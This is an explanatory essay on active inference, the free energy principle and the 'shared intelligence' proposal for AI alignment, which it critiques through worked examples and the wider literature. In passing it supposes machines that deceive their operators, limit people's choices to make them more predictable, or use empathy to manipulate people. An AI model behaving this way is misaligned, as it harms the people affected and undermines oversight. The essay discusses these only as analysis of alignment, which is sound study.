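# Active inference and shared human-AI intelligence as a route to alignment

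## Free energy, generative models and active inference

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act, and a method for building artificial ones. It treats all three activities as ways of minimising variational free energy, which roughly measures how badly an agent's model of the world fits its observations. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory over the past two decades, starting from statistics for brain scans. He and a group at VERSES, an AI company in Los Angeles, later proposed it as a foundation for AI. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead et al., 2024), a white paper first circulated in 2022, describes "shared intelligence", a network of people and machines that share parts of their models of the world and pool what they learn.

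The proposal bears on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, even in situations nobody foresaw. Alignment is separate from capability, and a very capable system with the wrong goal is worse than a weak one. Many alignment researchers start from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. If that is right, a machine could understand people perfectly and care nothing for them. Active inference seems to offer a way around this, because the white paper defines intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for one's own model of the world, and by that definition intelligent machines and intelligent people already have the same objective. That definition leaves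 open whether a shared formal objective gives agents shared values or only a shared way of recording whatever values each has. Answering that takes some mathematics, most of which can be illustrated with the example of a lawn.

### A model of a wet lawn

A generative model is an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world, and its own actions, produce what it observes. A state is hidden if the agent has to infer it from its observations. For example, an agent indoors might see the lawn but not the sky. Its model has two parts. The prior gives rain a probability of 0.2 before the agent looks out. The likelihood links the weather to the view. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 if it has rained and 0.1 if it has not, since dew or a neighbour's hose could also wet it. The models in published simulations have more parts, most importantly probabilities for how states change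 under each available action, but are built the same way.

The agent looks and sees wet grass. Rain and dew can both cause this, so wet grass has a total probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 under the model. Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.26 = 1.347 nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Dry grass would have had a surprise of only 0.301 nats. Surprise in this sense is not a feeling, and it depends on the model as much as on the observation. An agent that had heard a forecast and put the probability of rain at 0.8 would have a surprise of 0.301 nats on seeing the same wet grass. Statisticians call the probability of 0.26 the *evidence* for the model, so low surprise is the same as high evidence.

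Bayes' rule gives the agent's new belief in rain by dividing the probability of the rainy route by the total: 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.692. This is the exact posterior, the probability of rain given the model and the observation. It can be worked out on paper for two kinds of weather, but not for a realistic model, because the total runs over every combination of hidden causes. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, the engineer Bert de Vries (2026) considers a small model with 80 parameters that take ten values each. The sum has 10<sup>80</sup> terms, about the number of electrons in the universe.

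### Variational free energy

Variational inference gets round the sum by scoring guesses. Write $s$ for the hidden state, $o$ for the observation and $q(s)$ for whatever belief the agent currently holds, right or wrong. "Belief" here means a probability distribution and nothing grander. The variational free energy of that belief is

$$F[q] = \underbrace{D[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)]}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(o\mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

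and, equivalently,

$$F[q] = \underbrace{-\ln p(o)}_{\text{surprise}} \;+\; \underbrace{D[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)]}_{\text{gap from the exact posterior}}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D[q\|p]=\sum q\ln(q/p)$, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Both lines rearrange the average under $q$ of $\ln q(s)-\ln p(o,s)$. They differ only in whether they split the joint probability $p(o,s)$ into likelihood times prior or posterior times evidence.

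The first line is the one an agent can compute, since it needs only the prior, the likelihood and the agent's own belief. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy measures how well the belief, on average, predicts what the agent saw. The gap in the second line is never negative, so free energy is never below surprise, and equals it exactly when the belief is the true posterior. An agent that keeps adjusting $q$ to lower $F$ therefore approaches the Bayesian answer without computing the sum that was impossible to compute.

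For the wet lawn, in nats:

| Belief in rain after seeing wet grass | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy | Gap above surprise (1.347) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (keeps its prior) | 0 | 1.863 | 1.863 | 0.516 |
| 0.692 (exact posterior) | 0.566 | 0.781 | 1.347 | 0 |
| 0.9 (overreacts) | 1.146 | 0.325 | 1.471 | 0.124 |

The stubborn agent has no complexity penalty but loses a lot of accuracy. The agent that jumps to 0.9 predicts the wet grass best, but it still scores worse than the agent at 0.692 because it has moved further from its prior than one wet lawn justifies. Minimising free energy therefore includes a version of Occam's razor.

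In practice, an agent searches only among beliefs of a convenient form, such as bell curves, so the gap between free energy and surprise never fully closes. de Vries treats the remaining gap as a loss that comes from doing inference. On his reading, a crude model with good inference that needs little computation can beat a finer model with poor inference. This is a reason to care about free energy itself and not just surprise.

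Variational free energy has the same mathematical form as free energy in physics (energy minus entropy), but it is not the energy available to do work. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) point out in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that the entropy in the formula belongs to the agent's belief about the outside world. Minimising free energy raises that entropy, and usually lowers the entropy of the agent's own internal states. Changing $q$ is only one way to lower free energy. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) separate three kinds of unknown: states, parameters and structure. For the agent at the window, inferring a state means deciding whether it rained. Learning a parameter means finding out that the 0.1 for dew should have been 0.3. Selecting a structure means discovering that the model left out a sprinkler.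 All three lower free energy, each over a longer span of time than the one before.

### From brain scans to everything that persists

None of the ideas so far are specific to Friston, and statisticians used variational inference for years without drawing conclusions about living things. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same tool was applied to a growing range of problems. Friston's early contribution was a way to test, for each small volume of a brain scan, whether a stimulus had changed the signal. In that work, the generative model was the scientist's explanation of the scan. He went on to model how brain regions drive one another, using free energy to choose between rival models. Later he proposed that the brain has a generative model of its own. On this view, the brain predicts its sensory input and revises its beliefs when the predictions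 are wrong. An agent can also remove a prediction error by moving, which changes what it senses. A motor command is then a prediction about where the arm will be, which the body fulfils by moving the arm there.

The largest step was to extend the free energy principle beyond the brain. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) offered a heuristic proof, with simulations of a primordial soup, that a very broad class of random systems will *appear* to infer the state of their surroundings and act to preserve themselves. The main requirement is that the system has a Markov blanket.

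A Markov blanket is the statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings. Call the states inside $i$, the states outside $e$ and the states of the boundary $b$. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

$$p(i, e \mid b) = p(i \mid b)\,p(e \mid b),$$

so that anyone who knows the state of the boundary learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. The term comes from work on probability networks in the 1980s. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For the agent at the window, the view of the lawn is sensory and a hand on the garden tap is active. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use a living cell. If its blanket decays, nothing any longer distinguishes the cell from the fluid around it, and the cell has stopped existing.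 The blanket need not coincide with a skin or a membrane. It is a pattern of dependence among variables, and one can look for it around a neuron, an animal or a group.

How does one get from a boundary to inference? The version that de Vries gives has three assumptions. The system and its surroundings change over time partly by regular flow and partly at random. The system has a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding it in any given condition stays constant even though it keeps exchanging energy with the world: a cat's temperature wobbles, but in the same narrow band year after year. And there is a Markov blanket. Write $\alpha$ for the internal and active states together and $y$ for the sensory states. It follows that, apart from a circulating motion that leaves the probabilities alone,

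$$\dot{\alpha} \;\propto\; -\nabla_{\alpha}\big(-\ln p(\alpha, y)\big).$$

This means that the system's own states drift towards conditions that are probable for that kind of system. If we treat the long-run probabilities as a generative model, the quantity in brackets is surprise, and the system behaves as though it were reducing surprise.

This becomes inference if we treat the internal states as encoding a belief about the outside. The drift then counts as free energy minimisation. De Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not force this reading, and a blanket alone does not justify it either. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) lists a further condition, that the typical internal state for a given boundary state must correspond smoothly to the typical external state. Without some such correspondence, the internal states would not be about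 anything outside.

According to the free energy principle, any system that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimising free energy. Researchers disagree about whether the principle is a law, a description or a design. Friston and colleagues present it as a reversal of the usual question in biology. They ask what things must do if they exist, rather than what things must do in order to exist.

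An agent that keeps surprise low gathers evidence for its own model, which philosophers call self-evidencing. In this theory, the model describes the kind of thing the agent is, in the sense of the conditions in which one would expect to find it. A fish gathers evidence for the model "fish" while it is in water and loses it on the quay. Keeping surprise low therefore amounts to continuing to exist as the kind of thing one is. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy borrowed the term from the philosophy of science in *The self-evidencing agent*, where he also takes up the worry that the idea sounds circular, because the observations the model explains are themselves the evidence for it.

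This covers a very wide range of things. Parr and colleagues list organelles, organisms and societies. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the formulation includes coupled pendulums, which few people would call autonomous, and the white paper promises a theory that runs "from rocks to rockstars". Not all the principle's supporters are content with this breadth. Maxwell Ramstead, who co-wrote the white paper, said in the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) that the principle has in some respects "yet to live up to the hype". The breadth is a problem for alignment because, if a rock minimises free energy, we can infer very little about how a machine will treat people from the fact that it does so too. Whatever distinguishes a machine that treats people well from a rock, or from a machine that treats them badly, has to lie in its particular generative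 model.

### Acting on expectations

Rocks do not plan. For agents that do, free energy as defined so far is not enough, because it scores a belief against an observation and the observations that a plan will bring have not happened yet. Active inference therefore gives each plan (the literature says "policy") an *expected* free energy, worked out over the outcomes that the agent forecasts if it follows the plan. For a plan $\pi$,

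$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(o\mid c)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[p(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

where $q(o\mid\pi)$ is the forecast, $p(o\mid c)$ is the distribution of preferred outcomes, and $H$ is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. Preferences enter as prior beliefs: $p(o\mid c)$ says which outcomes the agent expects for itself, and so acts to bring about.

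Risk is the distance between what the agent forecasts and what it prefers. Ambiguity is how unreliably the observations would reveal the hidden state, and the white paper gives the example of a dark room, where switching on the light removes it. They are the future versions of complexity and inaccuracy. The same score also has a second form:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln p(o\mid c)]}_{\text{preference satisfaction}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)]\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

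Expanding the risk term leads from one to the other, because it contains minus the entropy of the forecast outcomes. Ambiguity is the entropy that would remain in those outcomes if the agent already knew the hidden state. Subtracting the ambiguity from the entropy of the outcomes gives the information gain, which is how much the agent can expect to learn about the state from an observation. A plan therefore scores low if it leads to preferred outcomes and the agent learns something on the way. Versions differ in detail. For instance, the risk term in de Vries compares hidden states ("it is not raining"), while the formula above compares outcomes ("the lawn looks dry").

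Advocates like the theory's information term best because it makes an agent curious without a separate curiosity bonus. Friston and colleagues argue that a fixed table of good actions for each state cannot reproduce this, since the value of looking depends on what the agent already believes. The lawn example supports their argument. Suppose the agent can also see a neighbour's lawn, which has the same odds of being wet. A glance at it is worth 0.320 nats of information if the agent has just seen that its own grass is wet, because rain is still uncertain, but only 0.045 nats if its own grass was dry, because rain is already unlikely. The argument is fair against methods that assign values to states of the world. It is weaker against planners that assign values to states of belief, an established tool in decision theory, because they also favour information when it will help later.

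Now give the agent a sprinkler. It can leave the lawn alone and look, in which case it forecasts wet grass with probability 0.26. Or it can run the sprinkler, after which the grass is wet with probability 0.9 whatever the weather, and looking at it reveals nothing about rain. Three agents share this model to the last decimal and differ only in $p(o\mid c)$. One is indifferent. One is a gardener, who expects to see wet grass with probability 0.9. One wants to mow and expects wet grass with probability 0.1. Their expected free energies, in nats, are these:

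| Agent | Leave the lawn alone and look | Run the sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| Gardener | 1.483 | 0.325 |
| Mower | 0.429 | 2.083 |

The indifferent agent leaves the tap alone only because it gains information by looking, and the difference between its two scores, 0.248, equals that information. In the standard scheme, an agent with no habits that favour one plan over another chooses each plan with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$. The gardener then runs the sprinkler about 76% of the time, and the mower leaves it off about 84% of the time. Both minimise expected free energy correctly, agree on every fact about rain and grass, and can work out what the other will do, but if they share a garden they will still conflict over whether to run the sprinkler.

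## The proposal for shared intelligence and the argument behind it

The white paper is about agents that exchange messages, unlike the gardener and the mower. Friston and colleagues trace the word "intelligence" to Latin roots meaning "between" and "to choose or read", and take it to mean the ability to understand one another. They argue that intelligence never arises in one agent alone, because there are nearly always other agents on the far side of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and they model that agent in turn.

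Friston and colleagues' main illustration is an elephant in a dark room. One person alone in the room would feel around, find a tail, several legs and a trunk, and conclude that an elephant is there. Six people standing around the room and calling out what they feel would reach that conclusion much faster. Friston and colleagues ask whether the six amount to one brain with twelve hands, and answer "Not quite". The six can pool what they feel only because each person already has the ideas of a tail, a leg and a trunk, and words for them.

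Mathematically, the six share a set of factors. A factor is one of the probability distributions that multiply together to make a generative model. For the agent at the window, the factors are the prior and the likelihood. Agents that share a factor can send each other their beliefs about it as a short list of probabilities, so each can use what the others observe. Friston and colleagues suggest that an agent should choose which messages to attend to the same way it chooses where to look, by how much information it expects to gain.

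The elephant story takes the shared factors for granted, but the white paper also makes a bolder claim about where they come from. Friston and colleagues write that when agents that gather evidence for their own models interact, they "will come to share a generative model", though perhaps only in part. They argue that gathering evidence for a model means making the world as predictable as possible, and that agents who share a model can predict each other. They address goals in one sentence, writing that "shared goals emerge from shared narratives", which shared generative models provide. They cite an earlier work for this and do not derive it. A derivation would have to add quite a lot, because people who agree that there is an elephant in the room can still disagree about what to do with it.

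Alignment comes up only in a short section on ethics. Friston and colleagues describe it there as the problem of aligning people's value systems with those of "hypothetical conscious AI agents", and discuss it as a matter of empathy or sympathy. By this they mean the ability of agents to share parts of their models, take each other's perspective, and understand the world in ways similar enough to coordinate. This definition leaves out wanting the other party to do well, which is most of what "sympathy" means in ordinary speech. LessWrong's *free energy principle*, a reference entry on a forum where much alignment research appears, nevertheless describes building such ecosystems as a proposed solution to the alignment problem.

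### From systemic to shared intelligence

The white paper ends with a roadmap of five stages. S0 is existing AI. Friston and colleagues rate the theory behind the other four as established, and rate their practical progress as follows:

| Stage | What marks it | Proof of principle | Deployment at scale | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0, systemic | Maps inputs to outputs so as to optimise a fixed value or cost, as deep learning does | – | – | Current AI |
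| S1, sentient | Has beliefs about the world, and plans so as to gain information and reach preferred outcomes | Established | Provisional | 6 months |
| S2, sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting, and not only what will happen | Established | Provisional | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Recognises the dispositions of users and other AIs and takes their perspective | Provisional | Provisional | 2 years |
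| S4, shared | Emerges as a collective from sympathetic machines and their partners, including people | Aspirational | Aspirational | 8 years |

Friston and colleagues use "sentient" to mean responsive to sensory impressions, not conscious. They equate S2 with what popular accounts call artificial general intelligence, and S4 with superintelligence, which they expect to be a planet-wide network rather than a single machine. They give no starting date for their timeframes. Counting from the first version, posted on 2 December 2022, would put sympathetic machines at the end of 2024 and shared intelligence at the end of 2030. Counting from the revised text of January 2024 would make both dates about thirteen months later.

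Calling the theory of the sympathetic stage "established" is generous. The work the roadmap cites for it is *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* (Friston and colleagues, 2020), which simulates two agents that ask and answer questions. The agents start with different beliefs and end up agreeing because each treats the other's answers as observations. This is decent evidence that agents who answer one another's questions will converge on the facts, but weak evidence that a machine could recognise what its users are like and what they want.

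The order of the stages also casts some doubt on the idea that alignment will emerge on its own. The roadmap schedules general intelligence a year before the ability to take a user's perspective. S1 and S2 machines already minimise free energy and have preferences in their generative models. If living among people were enough to make such agents sympathetic, sympathy would not need its own stage, but the roadmap treats it as something engineers still have to add.

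### The authors' own warnings

Among the dangers Friston and colleagues list is that shared intelligence could settle into an undesirable equilibrium. Sympathetic intelligence, they write, probably requires avoiding such equilibria, including ones like the predator–prey systems found in nature. They thank a colleague for raising the point but do not develop it, though it weakens the hopeful argument more than their brief treatment suggests. A lynx and a hare must each predict the other, the lynx to eat and the hare to avoid being eaten. Both species can persist for millions of years, so both count as gathering evidence for their own models. Yet any improvement in the lynx's model of the hare is bad for the hare. Agents can therefore predict each other well even when their interests are directly opposed.

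Another undesirable equilibrium is one without a healthy diversity of perspectives. Friston and colleagues reject the ant colony as a model for their network because most ants are replaceable copies. Each person knows something that nobody else does, and they argue that the network must protect people's individuality for architectural as well as moral reasons. Yet sharing models makes agents more alike. Friston and colleagues reply that belief sharing constrains both conformity and eccentricity, since unusual beliefs may appear but cannot, by definition, be the norm. This is not very reassuring, because it would also be true if almost everyone believed the same thing. In a footnote, they mention cases where agents that prefer certain partners end up in echo chambers.

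They also worry about power and bias. They ask who would have authority over a network that monitors itself and determines what is salient, and they call for ways to counterbalance abuses of power. Discriminatory data will produce unfair AI whatever technology the builders use, and the harm may be worse where a company deploys the system at industrial scale in an already unequal society. They claim that an auditor could query an explicit generative model and trace its inferences, which is hard to do with a large neural network. But the concerns "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means", and they expect that some combination of new social policies, government regulation and ethical norms will be needed.

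They add that they "are not pessimistic" and offer the human body as an example of nested systems that find a working balance. But the body is a favourable case, because nearly all of its cells carry the same genome and they die together. People and machines in a shared network would have neither of these reasons to cooperate.

### The argument in six steps

Nowhere in the white paper do the authors set out an argument that machines of this kind would come to share human values. Most of the pieces are there, however, and a sympathetic reader could put them together like this:

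1. Agents that persist minimise free energy. *The authors state this. It is their starting point.*
2. Other agents are a large source of surprise. *The authors state that the world an agent models consists almost invariably of other agents. The reader must add that these agents are hard to predict.*
3. Mutual predictability lowers free energy for each agent. *The authors state this informally, with the image of the hymn sheet.*
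4. So agents come to share generative models. *The authors state this, with the qualification that agents may share only some factors.*
5. Preferences are part of the generative model. *The authors state this outright. They even describe reward, as used in reinforcement learning, as a special case in which an agent has a precise preference for one privileged outcome.*
6. So agents come to share preferences and cooperate. *The authors go no further than the sentence about shared goals and narratives. The reader must supply the rest.*

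The last step does not follow, because agents can share some factors of their models without sharing preferences, which are only one factor. The gardener and the mower, for example, share every factor except preferences.

The need for predictability could close this gap only if agents predicted each other better when they wanted the same things. The garden example tests this. The gardener runs the sprinkler about 76% of the time, and the mower tries to predict when. If the mower has no idea what the gardener wants and forecasts 50%, its average surprise is 0.69 nats. If it assumes that the gardener's preferences match its own, it forecasts 16%, and its average surprise rises to 1.43 nats. If it knows that the gardener likes wet grass, it forecasts 76%, and its average surprise falls to 0.55 nats, the lowest that any fixed forecast can achieve. The mower therefore has a good reason to learn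 the gardener's preferences, but adopting them would not improve its forecasts any further.

A defender could reply that an agent's preferences may also change with experience, as some active inference models allow. A mower that works beside a gardener sees wet grass every day, and might eventually expect it and so prefer it. But if preferences drift towards whatever is common, people's preferences may drift towards the machines' rather than the other way round. An agent can also lower its surprise by acting on the world instead of changing its own model. A machine that finds people hard to predict could study them or limit their choices, and the six steps don't show which to expect.

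### Does convergence happen by itself?

The proposal can be read in two ways. On a strong reading, agents that minimise free energy and interact for long enough will come to share models, including preferences, on their own. This would challenge the orthogonality thesis, at least for machines that live among people. On a weak reading, shared models are a good design target, but engineers have to build them and decide what goes into them, including the machine's preferences, as they do with any other kind of AI. This reading is compatible with the thesis, and the proposal would have to compete with other alignment methods on how well it works.

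The white paper has sentences that fit both readings. The phrase "will come to share" fits the strong reading. But Friston and colleagues also call for a deliberate effort to optimise AI for "shareability", and for new languages and protocols through which machines can communicate. These would seem unnecessary if sharing happened on its own.

Roman Leventov, who was not part of the group that wrote the white paper, gave the most explicit statement of what agreement would achieve. In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023), he argued that goals matter less in active inference than people suppose. An agent compares plans, each a chain of actions and predicted states, and takes the first step of the best one. An observer would call one of those predicted states a goal, but the agent may abandon it at the next step. On this view, alignment should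 target the generative model, which Leventov divided roughly into methodology (how to reason, including about ethics), science (how the world works) and facts (what state the world is in). He argued that people and machines that agreed on all three should arrive at the same plans, so goal alignment "will take care of itself".

He also argued the converse, that agreeing on goals is probably futile without agreement on methods and science. His example is a machine asked to make people happy. It needs a theory of what happiness is, a way to tell who is happy, and a way to decide whether merging people with AI would be an acceptable method. This half of the thesis is persuasive, because two parties can agree on the word "happiness" and still disagree about what it means and how to bring it about.

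The first half depends on what Leventov means by ethics, which he treats as part of methodology. If ethics includes what to want, he has already assumed the agreement on goals that is supposed to follow on its own. If it covers only how to reason, the gardener and the mower are a counterexample, because they agree on methods, science and facts but still choose different plans. Leventov accepted a commenter's related objection about identical agents that compete for the same resources. He also thought researchers would first have to develop a theory of intelligent agents in which epistemology, rationality, logic and ethics fit together. His thesis is therefore stronger on what would follow from agreement than on how people and machines would reach it.

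Friston and Ramstead come closest to the strong reading when they write about communication. In *Federated inference and belief sharing* (2024), Friston, Parr, Ramstead and colleagues simulated three agents that watch the same scene from different positions and broadcast what they believe. Agents that began without a language developed a common one. The paper compares this with earlier simulations in which the alignment of agents' free energy minima "emerges endogenously". But the agents in the 2024 simulation developed a shared mapping from beliefs to signals, and shared preferences would be a separate result. The paper also concedes that the state that suits each individual may not suit the group.

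The phrase "emerges endogenously" comes from Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An active inference model of collective intelligence*, which the white paper cites as part of the theory behind S4. Where goals are concerned, the alignment in that model is not very endogenous. The authors replace each agent's goal with

$$\text{shared goal} + (1-\gamma)\times\text{private goal},$$

where $\gamma$ is the degree of alignment between two agents. At $\gamma = 0$ an agent gives its private goal the same weight as the shared one, and at $\gamma = 1$ the private goal drops out. The modellers set $\gamma$, and they assume that each agent knows which goals are shared. They admit that the operation "may seem quite artificial".

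Friston also co-authored *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), the fullest treatment of alignment to come out of this research programme. The paper defines an agent's well-being as the log evidence for its generative model. On its definition, a machine is aligned with a person if the machine's behaviour has high evidence under that person's model, which means that it behaves as the person expects and prefers. Da Costa and colleagues recognise the difficulty that a rock at rest does exactly what everyone expects but helps no one.

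The remedy Da Costa and colleagues propose, along with its caveats, fits the weak reading. They would design the machine to infer a person's model and to prefer outcomes in which that person comes to little harm. This is their version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm. They warn that empathy alone does not make an agent safe, because a competitor can use a good model of someone to manipulate them. They leave open how a machine should weigh one person's well-being against another's, which they call a complex ethical and societal question.

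According to a later passage in the same work, however, simulations suggest that populations may naturally converge until all agents share the same generative model "(and preferences)", though possibly on an evolutionary timescale. Convergence that slow would not help a company that plans to release an AI system next year. The work also notes that researchers still need to extend these simulations to agents that learn their own preferences, which are the agents that would need to converge.

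Ramstead and Friston made a more guarded claim with Mahault Albarracin, who also co-wrote the white paper, in *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2024). The paper borrows the word "protention" from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who used it for the implicit anticipation of what is about to happen. It argues that agents can achieve alignment if they "share similar enough goals and exist in similar enough environments". This supports only the weak reading, because similar goals are a condition for alignment and not a product of it. The paper also describes mutual predictability as a reduction in the group's *joint* free energy. The six-step argument needs a reduction for each agent, and the joint total can fall while one agent's free energy rises.

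Engineers have mostly taken the weak reading for granted. *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals* (de Vries, 2023), a companion to the white paper, describes the software that such agents would need. In its example, an engineer called Sarah has to build a four-legged robot that will enter a building and close a valve. The robot can work out its own sub-tasks and adapt its walk to the terrain. But de Vries expects Sarah to specify its generative model, or at least its prior preferences, so the robot does not acquire its goal by interacting with her.

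VERSES was bolder in its *Executive Summary of "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles"*, a plain-language version of the white paper for the public. The summary is also the closest thing to a statement of the view of Gabriel René, a co-founder of the company and the white paper's last-named author. The white paper describes sympathetic machines that recognise people's dispositions and take their perspective, and the summary adds that they "respond to the emotions and needs of others". The summary also promises that "our approach ensures that we remain integral participants", and it omits the white paper's warnings about predator–prey equilibria and the abuse of power. Its tone matches the strong reading, but VERSES gives no argument for that reading beyond those in the white paper.

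*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that understanding a partner is not enough for cooperation. In its simulations, pairs of agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The agents learned to predict their partners, and a separate number between 0 and 1 set how much weight each gave to its partner's payoff. There was effectively no mutual cooperation when that weight was 0, however much the agents learned about each other. When it was 0.5 for both, they cooperated with each other in about 83% of rounds. The modellers fixed the weights in advance, and the agents' interactions could not change them.

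## A description of everything or a design for some agents

The six-step argument begins with the premise that agents that persist minimise free energy, which can be read as at least three claims. The mathematical claim is that if a system has a Markov blanket and meets some further conditions, one can write its motion as a descent on free energy. Whether this is true depends only on the mathematics, not on what brains or machines are like. The empirical claim is that brains, or whole organisms, carry out something close to variational inference, and experiments could count against it. The design claim is that engineers can program an agent to compute free energy and lower it, which nobody disputes because such programs exist.

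The argument works only if the premise applies to future AI systems and implies something about how they will behave. It is hard to find a version of the premise that does both.

### Rocks, saboteurs and language models

The premise may cover everything that persists. Friston and colleagues suggest this reading in the white paper when they write that "everything that exists can be described as engaging in inference". The premise would then apply to every future AI system, but also to viruses, dictatorships and machines that deceive their operators. As the example of the rock showed, a premise this broad cannot separate aligned machines from misaligned ones.

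The sprinkler example shows how accommodating the description is. An agent that prefers wet grass with probability $c$ will run the sprinkler with probability $f$, where

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = 0.64\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} - 0.248.$$

Here 0.64 is how much the sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass (from 0.26 to 0.9), and 0.248 is the information the agent gives up by running it. For any $f$ strictly between 0 and 1, some $c$ solves the equation. A faulty valve that opens at random half the time matches an agent that prefers wet grass with probability 0.60. A saboteur who floods the lawn 99 days in 100 matches one that prefers it with probability 0.9995. An observer must already know how often the tap opens to fit $c$, and learns nothing more from the fit.

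In *The math is not the territory*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2021) points to the complete class theorem in statistics. Under certain assumptions, any procedure that makes decisions by minimising some loss is the best Bayesian procedure for some prior. So someone who sets out to describe a system in Bayesian terms will usually find a generative model that fits it.

The description becomes informative once the observer fixes the model and uses it to predict something new. A valve that opens at random 76% of the time looks exactly like the gardener. But if a forecast raises the probability of rain to 0.8, the gardener should run the sprinkler only 53% of the time, while the valve will still open 76% of the time. This tests only one particular model of the tap, and a failed prediction would not count against the free energy principle.

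The white paper also supports reading the premise as a design choice. Just after the remark about everything that exists, Friston and colleagues write that new AI systems "should be designed to implement, or embody, a specific perspective", with explicit beliefs about the world. But engineers can choose differently, and most have. Companies build today's language-model agents by training a network to predict text and then using reinforcement learning to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The text-prediction stage does lower average surprise, but only about text that people have already written, not about what will happen to the model when it acts. Nor does anyone write down a distribution of preferred outcomes for such an agent, as the modeller did for the gardener. One can still describe the finished agent as minimising free energy, but only in the same sense as the faulty valve.

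The empirical claim that brains perform variational inference does not solve the problem either. If true, it is useful to know when building a machine that has to understand people, but we can't infer the machine's goals from it.

### Whose boundary is it?

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that Markov blankets alone cannot separate real agents from everything else, though a supporter of the universal reading might hope they could. They distinguish two meanings of the term. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables in a scientist's statistical model that screens off one variable from the rest. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism. Bruineberg and colleagues object that free-energy theorists establish results about the model and then draw conclusions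 about the world.

Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is Friston's simulated primordial soup. After the particles settled, Friston drew up a table of which particles affected which, took the eight most densely connected as the "inside", and identified the Markov blanket around them. The result looks rather like a cell with a membrane. But the table recorded only electrochemical influences. The particles also exerted Newtonian forces on one another, and Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for leaving those out. The method also needs someone to specify which particles are inside before it can find the boundary.

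They give a second example, the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's spinal neurons can fire because a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or because the patient's brain sends a command to kick. If the brain's command is the internal state, its Markov blanket has to include the neurons it acts on and anything else that acts on those neurons, because once we know the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a command from the brain less likely. The hammer is therefore part of the patient's Markov blanket, which is statistically correct, although nobody would consider it part of the patient's boundary.

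Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that free-energy theorists can treat blankets as a modelling tool, which is harmless but doesn't establish where agents begin and end. The alternative is to add metaphysical premises, but then any conclusions about those boundaries depend on the premises, not the mathematics. This matters for shared intelligence because the white paper describes intelligent systems as nested inside one another at every scale. If a modeller can place a blanket around a company, a city or a network of people and machines, the blanket is not evidence that the members have a common interest.

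Andrews reaches a similar conclusion in a friendlier spirit, calling the free energy principle an "empty formalism" that describes nothing until someone adds an interpretation. The same equations can describe different things under different interpretations. Alfred Lotka published a set in 1910 to describe chemical reactions, and Vito Volterra used equivalent ones in 1926 to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic multiplied when the First World War stopped the fishing. The principle's emptiness would explain how researchers have drawn both dualist and materialist theories of mind from it. Andrews does not count this emptiness as a fault, and regards the demand that the principle be falsifiable as a category error, like asking what evidence supports Conway's Game of Life, a simple program that mathematicians and biologists explore to see what patterns emerge.

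In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston argue that the charge of confusing map and territory is itself mistaken. A related defence, *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024), argues that the free energy principle is useful because it keeps track of how a model depends on the thing modelled, and that critics have misread this as confusing the two. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) take a middle position in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They accept that sliding from a modelling tool to a claim about reality is dangerous, but think the two lie on a continuum, with no sharp divide.

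These replies may well be enough to defend the principle as a way to build models. They give much less support to the alignment argument, because a tool that is good for modelling every kind of system works just as well for hostile ones.

### How many systems qualify?

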